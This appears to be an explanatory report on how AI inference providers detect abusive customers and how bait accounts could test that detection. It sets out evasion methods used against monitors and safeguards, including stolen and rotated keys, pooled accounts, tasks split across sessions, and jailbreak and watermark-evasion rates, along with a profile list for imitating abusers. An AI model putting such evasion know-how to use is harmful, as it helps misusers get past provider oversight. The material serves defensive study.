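# Detecting abusive customers of AI inference providers, and testing the detection with planted bait accounts

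## What inference providers see of their customers, and what a bait test is

An inference provider is a company that runs AI models on its own computers and sells or gives away access to the models. "Inference" means running a trained model on an input, usually a piece of text called a prompt, to produce an output. Few organisations have the hardware, data and engineers to run a large model themselves, as *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out, so most people and companies use a provider. Some customers use the models for fraud, espionage, hacking or weapons work, which providers' published rules forbid. Use that breaks these rules is called misuse, especially when it helps someone do serious harm.

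Large providers run automatic systems to find abusive customers. It is hard to judge whether these systems work, even from inside the provider. A bait test is one way to find out. Authorised testers plant activity on the live service that looks like misuse, then check whether the provider notices and responds.

### Four kinds of provider

The simplest kind of inference provider is a laboratory selling its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. The laboratory writes the rules, runs the model and holds the customer's account, so it can read the traffic and close the account. Under Google's *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini models, automated systems scan usage, staff review projects that repeatedly look suspicious, and Google keeps prompts and outputs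 for 55 days to support these checks.

A cloud platform rents out computing and also offers other companies' models. The customer's contract is with the cloud company, and the laboratory that made the model may never see any of the traffic. Microsoft states that prompts sent to the OpenAI models on its Foundry platform are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft first reviews traffic automatically, and its employees can read only traffic that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern.

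Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has a similar arrangement for some of Anthropic's models. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, may have people review the part that a classifier flags, and does not pass the stored text to Anthropic. Such terms change quickly. In June 2026, AWS was telling customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 to switch on a setting that let AWS share their traffic with model makers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policies apply to its most capable models on every platform, including third-party clouds, so one company can set rules for traffic that another holds.

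Some inference providers host open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. The host serves these models for a fee. DeepInfra, one such host, generally logs only metadata, such as a request's ID and cost, but reserves the right to inspect a small portion of requests for debugging or security. It also acts as a router for Google's and Anthropic's models, forwarding requests for them to those companies.

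A router passes each request to another company, the host, which runs the model. OpenRouter and Hugging Face both offer this service. According to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*, customers don't need an account with the host for routed requests, because Hugging Face handles the billing.

### One request, from end user to host

Suppose a small company sells a writing assistant. The company is the customer, because it holds the account with the provider. The person typing into the assistant is the end user, who may not know which model the assistant uses or whose computers that model runs on.

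The company sees this person's text, their login or email address, their payment card if the assistant costs money, and the IP address of their device. Its software then combines the text with its own instructions, earlier messages and perhaps some documents, and sends the resulting prompt to a router.

The router can read each request as it passes through. It has the company's payment details and sees the network address of the company's server, but it can't tell from that address where the end user is. It may keep little of what it sees. By default, OpenRouter stores only metadata such as length and response time, not prompts or answers. It does screen passing traffic for child sexual abuse material, and for certain endpoints it or the host may retain text to prevent abuse. Hugging Face also stores no request or answer text when it routes, according to its *Security & Compliance* page,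 and keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days. OpenRouter tells its customers that each host has its own retention policy, so what happens to the text after routing depends on the host.

The host receives the text because its model needs it to answer, but the connection and the payment come from the router. The host gets at most a pseudonym for the end user. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* feature lets a customer attach a stable identifier for each end user, which OpenRouter includes in a hash (a scrambled code that does not reveal the original) before sending it on. If the customer attaches none, all its end users share one identity at the host, and one abuser can get the whole account blocked.

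Customers who buy directly from an AI lab face the same choice. OpenAI's *Safety checks* documentation describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. If the organisation sends "safety identifiers" for its end users, OpenAI can block a single user instead. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Their usefulness also depends on the customer's honesty and competence, because a blocked person who can open a new account in the customer's app gets a new identifier.

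The company with the best view of the text often cannot tell who wrote it. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS can all trace requests to an identified account, but notes that this falls short of the full know-your-customer checks that banks use to verify identity. The tracing also stops at the account, and providers leave it to the customer to identify the people who use its app.

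### How an abuser hides among innocent users

A company can have legitimate reasons to hide its end users. DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, runs a chat service on other companies' models. It strips out IP addresses and other personal metadata and sends every prompt through its own servers. DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* explains that the prompts then appear to come from DuckDuckGo. If one of its users asked for help with a scam, the provider would see a suspicious prompt from a well-known company and little else. Banning DuckDuckGo's account would cut off everyone who uses the service.

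Abusers can also spread one operation over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that gave rival laboratories access to its Claude models, which the laboratories used to copy the models' abilities. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Such networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds, so no single platform carried all of it. A single prompt could look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, arriving through hundreds of coordinated accounts, revealed the operation. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in one case, shared payment methods, with some help from other companies that had seen the same actors.

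Google's threat intelligence group lists several publicly available tools for this kind of pooling, which gather many accounts behind one address, and warns that they can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring. Most people who use a reseller are probably not criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", undocumented services that resell access on their own credentials, often into countries where the AI labs do not sell. It found these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. A provider that spots a reseller learns that someone is breaking its terms, but not who the end users are or whether they intend harm.

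The request may not reach the provider named in the advertisement. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a method that identifies a model from its answers, and 11 failed.

### The basic terms, with examples

The examples in the table describe one invented provider with 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its monitor flags 1,079 accounts, 80 of them correctly.

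| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One prompt sent to a model, with the answer | Someone asks for a cover letter and gets one |
| Session | A run of requests that belong together | Twelve requests in an hour, all about one broken program |
| Account | The record under which a customer signs up, pays and sends traffic | The writing-assistant company's account, with all its end users inside it |
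| Monitor | Any automatic system that reads traffic or account data and scores how suspicious it is | A program gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1 for likely help with malware |
| Flag | A monitor's report that a request, session or account has passed its alarm threshold | A prompt scores 0.9 where the threshold is 0.8 |
| Enforcement | What the provider does after a flag | A warning email, then a ban |
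| Base rate | The share of all requests or accounts that are in fact misuse | 100 of 100,000 accounts, or 0.1% |
| Detection rate (recall) | The share of misuse that the provider catches | 80 of 100 abusive accounts, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | The share of legitimate requests or accounts that the monitor wrongly flags | 999 of 99,900 legitimate accounts, or 1% |
| Precision | The share of flags that are correct | 80 of 1,079 flags, or 7.4% |

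A detection rate can refer to requests or to accounts, and the difference matters. An abusive account might send 10,000 requests, of which three are harmful. A monitor that catches one of the three has detected 33% of the harmful requests, but that one may be enough for the provider to find the account.

### The misses that nobody counts

The invented provider could easily calculate its precision. Its staff would review the 1,079 flagged accounts, judge 80 of them abusive, and divide 80 by 1,079. They could also closely estimate the false-positive rate, because the total number of accounts is known and nearly all of them are legitimate.

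The detection rate is another matter. In symbols it is

detection rate = caught / (caught + missed)

and the provider has no count of the missed. Eighty bans are what it would see if 100 abusive accounts existed, for a detection rate of 80%. They are also what it would see if there were 10,000, for a detection rate of 0.8%. The false-positive rate would hardly differ between the two cases (1.0% against 1.1%), and precision would not differ at all. A rising number of bans has the same ambiguity, since it could come from a better monitor or from more abuse. Anthropic could count the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the three copying campaigns it found. It could not count the accounts in a campaign that it never noticed.

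A provider can look for missed abusers by reading a random sample of the accounts that its monitor did not flag. If there were 20 among 98,921 unflagged accounts, reviewers would have to read about 4,900 accounts to expect to find one, including a great deal of innocent people's text. They would also have to recognise the abuser, which is doubtful when the harmful work is spread over many accounts or looks like ordinary programming.

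### What a bait test is

A bait test gets around this problem by adding a known amount of misuse, or activity that looks like it. Authorized testers set up bait accounts that imitate those of abusive customers and run them alongside real accounts in the live system. If they plant 50 and the provider catches 30, the detection rate on the bait is 60%, and the testers know which 20 it missed. They can also measure false alarms by planting accounts whose activity is legitimate but resembles misuse. The results apply to real abusers only to the extent that the bait resembles them, so testers spend most of their effort designing the accounts.

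In a bait test, testers score how the provider treats the account, not whether the model refuses. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes policies on what users may do from policies on what the model may do. Laboratories test the model a good deal. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for instance, runs in-depth tests on topics that the company's usage policy covers. But a model can refuse a request forty times while the customer keeps rewording it and the provider does nothing. Or the model can answer, and the provider can ban the customer a week later. The provider would pass a refusal test in the first case and fail it in the second, but a bait test could give the opposite results.

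A public benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples on which anyone can score a monitor. It is cheap to run, repeatable and useful for comparing monitors. It doesn't test whether the monitor was running on the abuser's traffic, whether anyone read the flag, or whether the ban reached the abuser's other accounts. Research on these services has a similar gap. In the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, researchers had tried defences on production services less than half as often as they had tried attacks.

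In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its live systems. A good report proves that there is at least one way past the defenses, but nobody records the failed attempts, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. As of December 2026, no provider or outside tester appears to have published a bait test of how an inference provider polices its accounts.

### People with no provider

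Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware sends no requests to a provider, so there is no traffic to read, no account to ban, and nothing for a bait test to test. Running a model privately also means giving up less capability than it once did. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, puts open-weight models about three months behind closed ones on average. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI use against a state-level operator with its own inference hardware, and judged seventeen inadequate and none adequate.

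A few indirect signals of private use remain. Download sites count downloads, and some developers ask for contact details first. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), discussing AI-made sexual abuse images, notes that such records can show who obtained a model but cannot control what that person does with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests inferring private misuse from the abuse that providers see on comparable paid services, but concedes that this does not close the gap in what can be observed. Any abuse that the providers miss will also be missing from the inference.

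People who rent hardware from a cloud company are a partial exception, because the company at least knows who pays and how much computing they use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses monitoring for unusual bursts of inference, such as a search for software vulnerabilities might need, but presents it as uncertain whether they would stand out from other customers' usage.

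## What abusive customers have looked like

Much of the public evidence about abusive customers comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish reports on accounts they have banned. The companies sometimes explain how they found an account, but often describe only what the customer was doing.

### 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to match their activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This probably left out people whom Anthropic banned after a handful of requests, so the 832 accounts are likely to be busier than the average banned account.

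Most of the 832 accounts used the model to prepare attacks; 574 (69%) used it to develop attack tools, and 560 of those worked on malware. About 65% sought help disguising malicious files or code. Far fewer used the model once inside a victim's network, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others. Four in five misused Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs programs, so much of this activity would have looked like ordinary software development at first glance.

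Guru and colleagues found that counting the techniques each account uses is a poor way to pick out skilled attackers. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

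This is probably because the model supplies the expertise. The median account used 16 techniques. Five years ago, that might have pointed to a mature, well-funded team, but now one person can ask the model for all of them. The highest-scoring case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human input.

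The attacker's apparent technical skill was also a weak indicator, with a correlation of 0.28. Lateral movement was a better one. Accounts that used the model for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap probably exists because the score counts impact. Even so, a monitor would do better to look for work inside live networks than to count techniques.

### Four cases from 2026

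Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved stolen API keys, which are secret strings that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider can identify and bill the customer. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to leak it, took keys during their break-ins. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform, among other attacks.

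Anthropic does not say what exposed the key. Identity and payment checks would have helped little, because the account belonged to a real customer. The provider's best chance was to notice a change in how the account was used, such as new kinds of work arriving from unfamiliar addresses. A French-speaking hacktivist made even that difficult by using a tool that switched between stolen keys and blended the traffic into that of their owners. The hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys.

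The state espionage operator in the report paid more attention to security software than to the provider. Anthropic links this operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group, and counted more than 20 targeted organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It doesn't say how it first found this operator either. AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malware, and kept modifying, rebuilding and rechecking it until none did. One round of this might look like a programmer fixing a failed test, but a monitor that kept a memory across sessions could detect the repeated cycle.

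The first alarm in one biology case came in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological safety classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous biology, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, though similar work can also lead to vaccines. Staff investigated because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. They found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service with zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

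Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator then changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, so Anthropic would probably see fewer of the requests that had alerted it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

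The fourth case is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, they ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 900 per account, which a busy business customer could easily reach. But the operators put the same instruction in each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and identical text across thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts is much harder to explain as legitimate use.

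Anthropic says it looks for irregular metadata and has classifiers for this kind of copying, but it doesn't say which of these caught Alibaba. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to another. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has linked more than 15,000 accounts to a distillation campaign against its own models.

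### Accounts that came to light through outsiders

Abusers also leave traces on social media, in phishing emails and on victims' computers, where other people may notice them before the provider does. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, traced to China, that wrote posts on both sides of American political arguments. OpenAI banned them after a lead from Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation promoting a fake think tank.

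Published research on hackers can also help providers identify abusive customers. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI matched accounts with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A provider can check for such a match without reading any prompts. OpenAI (2025) also linked a set of malware-writing accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because they had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram.

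In its September report, Anthropic explains what led it to each of nine influence operations. It learned of two from tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and one from OpenAI. It credits its internal detections for two others and its own investigations for the remaining five. Nine selected cases can't establish how often outsiders lead the company to such operations. An "internal investigation" may also have started with a newspaper article, so the number of these cases that outsiders brought to light could be more than two.

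In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators appeared to control a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff did not know whom they worked for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. OpenAI concluded that the Russians ran the centre because the reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). A monitor that searched only for propaganda would have missed most of this activity. Johnson does not say what first led OpenAI to the accounts.

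### Resold and pooled accounts

Stolen keys often end up with resellers. According to Anthropic, criminals collect keys from public code, mobile apps and websites and sell them through brokers, and fraudulent resellers then rotate through the keys until they stop working. The traffic on a single key may therefore come from both its owner and any number of a reseller's customers.

Anthropic found a relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it to draft an entire grant application for dual-use virus research in about an hour. That customer's aim was clear from the request, but identifying the account as a relay required other evidence. Someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before use, and its logins came through proxies also used by a banned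 "account farm".

Some end users don't know that they are using the provider. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly forwarding requests for its own Kimi models to Claude and showing customers Claude's answers. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, too few for a per-account volume limit to catch.

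Reading the conversations can also fail to reveal abuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that the users believed they were talking to humans. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks, and Anthropic notes that it often shuts such accounts down through its general checks for fake or abusive accounts. Those checks can catch an account even when its conversations look innocent.

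### Signals, and who can see them

The cases suggest five groups of signals. A provider's place between the end user and the model determines which of them it can see.

| Signal | Examples | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Requests for malware; internal reports about an operation; orders for large batches of short political comments | Any lab, cloud platform, host or router that handles the text, if its own terms allow it to look |
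| Behaviour over time | The same template in hundreds of sessions; malware rebuilt after each detection; a sudden change in an old account's work | The company that holds the account, if it keeps records. A host behind a router sees many customers mixed together |
| Identity and payment | Disposable email addresses; virtual or stolen cards; many accounts created at once | The company that signs up and bills the customer: a lab or host selling directly, a cloud platform, or a router |
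| Network | VPNs; residential proxies; an address shared with banned accounts | The company that receives the customer's connection. It sees an end user's own address only if that person connects directly |
| Outside leads | A tip from another provider; a published list of hackers' email addresses or domains | Any provider, but it needs records to match the lead against |

Some signals don't require stored text. A router that keeps only the time and length of each request could still detect a script that sends identical batches all night, but it could not determine whether the batches were fake news or product descriptions.

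Most of these signals are weak on their own. Many people use VPNs for privacy or because their employer requires it. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a VPN was one clue among several. The users wrote emails for a supposed Hong Kong company, but they prompted in the simplified characters used in mainland China and mostly worked mainland business hours. The clearest evidence often comes from customers who talk about their work. The accounts in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) uploaded a report on building social media accounts that evade detection, and one user described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters.

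### Profiles for bait accounts

The 832-account study suggests that most cyber bait should ask for help with preparing attacks, through a coding tool, with a smaller number of accounts working inside a simulated victim's network. Other cases supply less obvious profiles:

- A freelancer with one harmful project. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team that was building software for attack drones. The team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Bait of this kind needs a lot of real work around the harmful part.
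- An office worker whose requests look dull. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, to get European goods around export controls. A few briefings to a director spelled out the purpose, but most of the requests gave no hint of it.
- The back office of a scam. OpenAI banned a romance-scam network, very likely in Cambodia, that had both ChatGPT accounts and an API customer. Its staff translated messages between supervisors and workers and wrote daily reports on how much money to take from each victim. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.
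- A producer of fake news in bulk. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a script that ordered 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time.
- Someone who breaks a job into pieces. An Iranian malware developer spread work over free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small tasks across later sessions.
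- A thief with a stolen key. Testers would need an account with weeks of plausible business traffic before the "theft", because a new account would give the monitor no past behaviour to compare.

The same reports contain examples that testers can copy when they plant harmless lookalikes, the legitimate accounts used to measure false alarms. An operator in Kenya ordered batches of 50 political tweets written to look spontaneous, and used the same template to advertise shops. A lookalike could order openly branded adverts in similar batches. The drone team's eight ordinary accounts and the civilian biology that Anthropic found in its 30-day search are also good examples to copy.

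### What the reports leave out

Providers caught all the customers described here and chose which ones to write about. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. Such cases can't give a detection rate, however many there are, because they leave out the customers who weren't caught.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Among the 832 accounts, the share at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as attackers moving into more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The reports do include some safeguard failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention, though this case doesn't show how often the safeguards fail.

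Customers can also leave for another provider. Anthropic watched employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu switch from Anthropic's most protected public model to an older Claude model and a rival lab's model, because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that abusers increasingly seem to use several models. Each provider then sees only part of the work, and one with little monitoring may never recognise its part as abuse.

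Anthropic and OpenAI know the habits of the customers in the published cases, and Anthropic says it feeds what it learns from each investigation back into its detection systems. Bait that copies those cases closely will probably be easier to catch than abusers no one has found yet, so the detection rate on that bait is likely to be higher than the rate for real abusers.

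## Building monitors that read requests, sessions and whole accounts

A monitor can read a single request, a whole session or everything an account has sent. Monitors that read more catch more abuse, but they cost more to run and take longer, so providers often run a cheap monitor on all traffic and more expensive ones only on what looks suspicious.

### A classifier on every prompt and answer

The cheapest text monitor to run is a classifier, usually a small language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It reads the prompt before the main model answers, and it can also read the answer on its way back to the customer. One version of Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download, has 8 billion weights. That is small compared with the models it monitors, so a provider can afford to run it on every request.

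Filters like this did badly in early tests. In January and February 2025, the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared several filters then on the market with general-purpose models told to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that the general-purpose models did better. Two of the filters caught none of the plainly worded questions in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. Some filters had learned to recognise jailbreaks, the tricks people use to make a model ignore its rules, rather than harm, so they would flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it used a jailbreak. CeSIA could not test the systems that the large AI labs use privately.

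Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are one of those systems. Anthropic writes down what is allowed and what is forbidden, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them. In automated tests, according to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38%. The output classifier reads each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, so it can stop a harmful answer before it is finished. But this early version increased the computing power needed for inference by 23.7%.

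A classifier is best at detecting requests that are clearly harmful from their text alone, and does poorly when the harm depends on who is asking or what the same customer asked earlier.

### Probes that read the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Activations encode information about the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. The model computes activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

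The simplest type, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. Retraining the main model's last layer as a detector worked even better, beating separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

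Probes can fail on traffic that differs from their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones. This matters for misuse through coding tools, where a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One remedy is to have a language model check what the probe flags. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now do this, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026).

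Only the company that runs the model can read its activations, so a router that forwards requests can't use a probe, and a lab whose model runs on someone else's cloud needs the cloud company's cooperation to use one. A probe works only on the model it was built for, so each new model needs its own probe.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, November 2026) reports results for the Iris Cyber Probe, which is designed for long sessions in which a model uses tools. The probe is built on top of Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model, and has about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as Beam.

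At each token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one of Beam's layers and compresses them to 64 numbers. It uses those 64 numbers to update a memory of 128 numbers, then calculates a harm score between 0 and 1 from the memory. The score therefore depends on the whole conversation up to that token. The memory resets to zero for each new conversation.

The training data came from 52,387 conversations. Just over half came from deployment, and about a third came from an automated attacker that tried to get models to carry out harmful computer tasks. The rest came from outside vendors. A language model divided the conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then labelled the chunks by working through a set of questions about the company's cyber policy, leaving a chunk unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. This produced just over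 a million labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful.

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with several language models that read the text, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign sessions in a validation set, then repeated the comparison at 1%. The table gives the results on 6,282 new sessions.

| What the monitor caught | Iris probe | Kimi K3 reading text |
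|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks, 5% threshold | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Sessions containing harm, 5% threshold | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful chunks, 1% threshold | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Sessions containing harm, 1% threshold | 80.2% | 64.9% |

The headline figures of 93.1% and 72.7% matter most to a provider that wants to interrupt a harmful answer. A provider deciding whether to investigate an account needs only one correct flag per session, and by that measure the two monitors performed almost equally at the 5% threshold. The probe's lead is clearer at 1%, which is closer to what a large provider could tolerate, since nearly all its sessions are innocent.

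The comparison also favours the probe somewhat, because the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. The probe had a million examples labelled by that process, while Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt at each chunk.

The benign sessions used to set the thresholds were deliberately difficult, and the probe flagged ordinary work less often. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from another dataset at the 5% threshold and 0.09% at the 1% threshold. The probe did less well on isolated questions. At the 1% threshold, it caught 67.6% of 1,000 harmful cyber requests and wrongly flagged 15 of 750 benign ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and wrongly flagged one. When Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors at equally low false-positive rates, all three text monitors outperformed the probe. A provider that mostly answers single questions might therefore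 be better off with a text classifier.

They also replayed successful attacks on Beam by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attacker's attempts had succeeded. With it, 0.56% would have succeeded without being flagged by the end of the answer. The attacker had never faced the probe, so this doesn't show how well the probe would work against attackers who had adapted to it.

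The effect of running the probe depends on whether it has its own GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Beam ran on four GPUs and served 64 users at once. With the probe on a fifth GPU, Beam's output fell by only 0.6%, but the provider had to pay for the extra GPU, and output per GPU fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the original four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

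### Monitors with a secret key

Providers that host open-weight models have an extra problem because an attacker can download the same model and the same public classifier, or train a similar probe, and look for weaknesses in private. The provider sees nothing until the attacker has found something that works.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to solve this with a secret. The provider uses a secret key to pick a random direction in the space of activations. It then retrains the model slightly, so that its activations lean towards that direction when an answer breaks the rules and away from it otherwise. Another part of the training keeps the model's answers close to the original ones. To check an answer, the provider measures how closely the activations line up with the secret direction:

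similarity = (h · w) / (|h| |w|)

Here h is the list of activations for one token and w is the secret direction. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The monitor averages the similarity over the tokens in the answer, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the answer if the average is too high. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so an attacker who practises against a direction they generated themselves learns little about the secret one.

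Aremu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, with every monitor set to flag 1% of benign answers. Attackers who knew the method but not the key got 37% of their harmful answers past it. Similar attackers got 79% to 93% past two public classifiers and an ordinary probe.

However, the 37% figure makes the watermark look more robust than it is. The same attack evaded the watermark 68% of the time when it was built without any knowledge of the monitor, so practising against the wrong key had made the attack worse. With the more effective version of the attack for each monitor, the evasion rate was 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the others. The watermark still did better, but by a smaller margin. Across four families of ordinary jailbreaks, it missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers.

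The retraining also made the model slightly less capable. Its score on one coding benchmark fell from 82.3% to 80.1%, and its scores on other tests fell less or not at all. More importantly, the tests assumed that attackers never find out whether the monitor has flagged them, but a blocked answer or an instant ban would tell them. The key probably protects a provider best if the monitor flags attackers silently and the provider acts later.

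### A second model that reads the session

A language model can read a whole conversation, even a long one, and judge it much as a human reviewer would. It can apply a written policy without special training. It can also give its reasons, which helps the person who checks the flag.

The drawback is that the monitor has to read much more text. Suppose a session has 40 messages of 200 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 8,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 164,000 tokens, about 20 times as many, and this total roughly quadruples if the session doubles in length. Providers can reduce the computation by reusing earlier results, by checking less often, or by sending the monitor only the sessions that a probe has flagged.

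*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Nearly half the transcripts involve prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads and the customer is the victim. The rest cover customers who split a harmful goal into three to thirteen smaller requests within one session. They include 582 harmful transcripts, 583 harmless ones for comparison, another 582 harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in, and 1,644 in which the agent refuses at some point.

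Most of these monitors could tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. A common measure of this is AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would score 1. On the split requests, monitors that read the whole session scored about 0.95. Even a model with 2 billion parameters kept its AUC at 0.90 or above, so a session monitor doesn't have to be large.

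### Flags at the wrong moment

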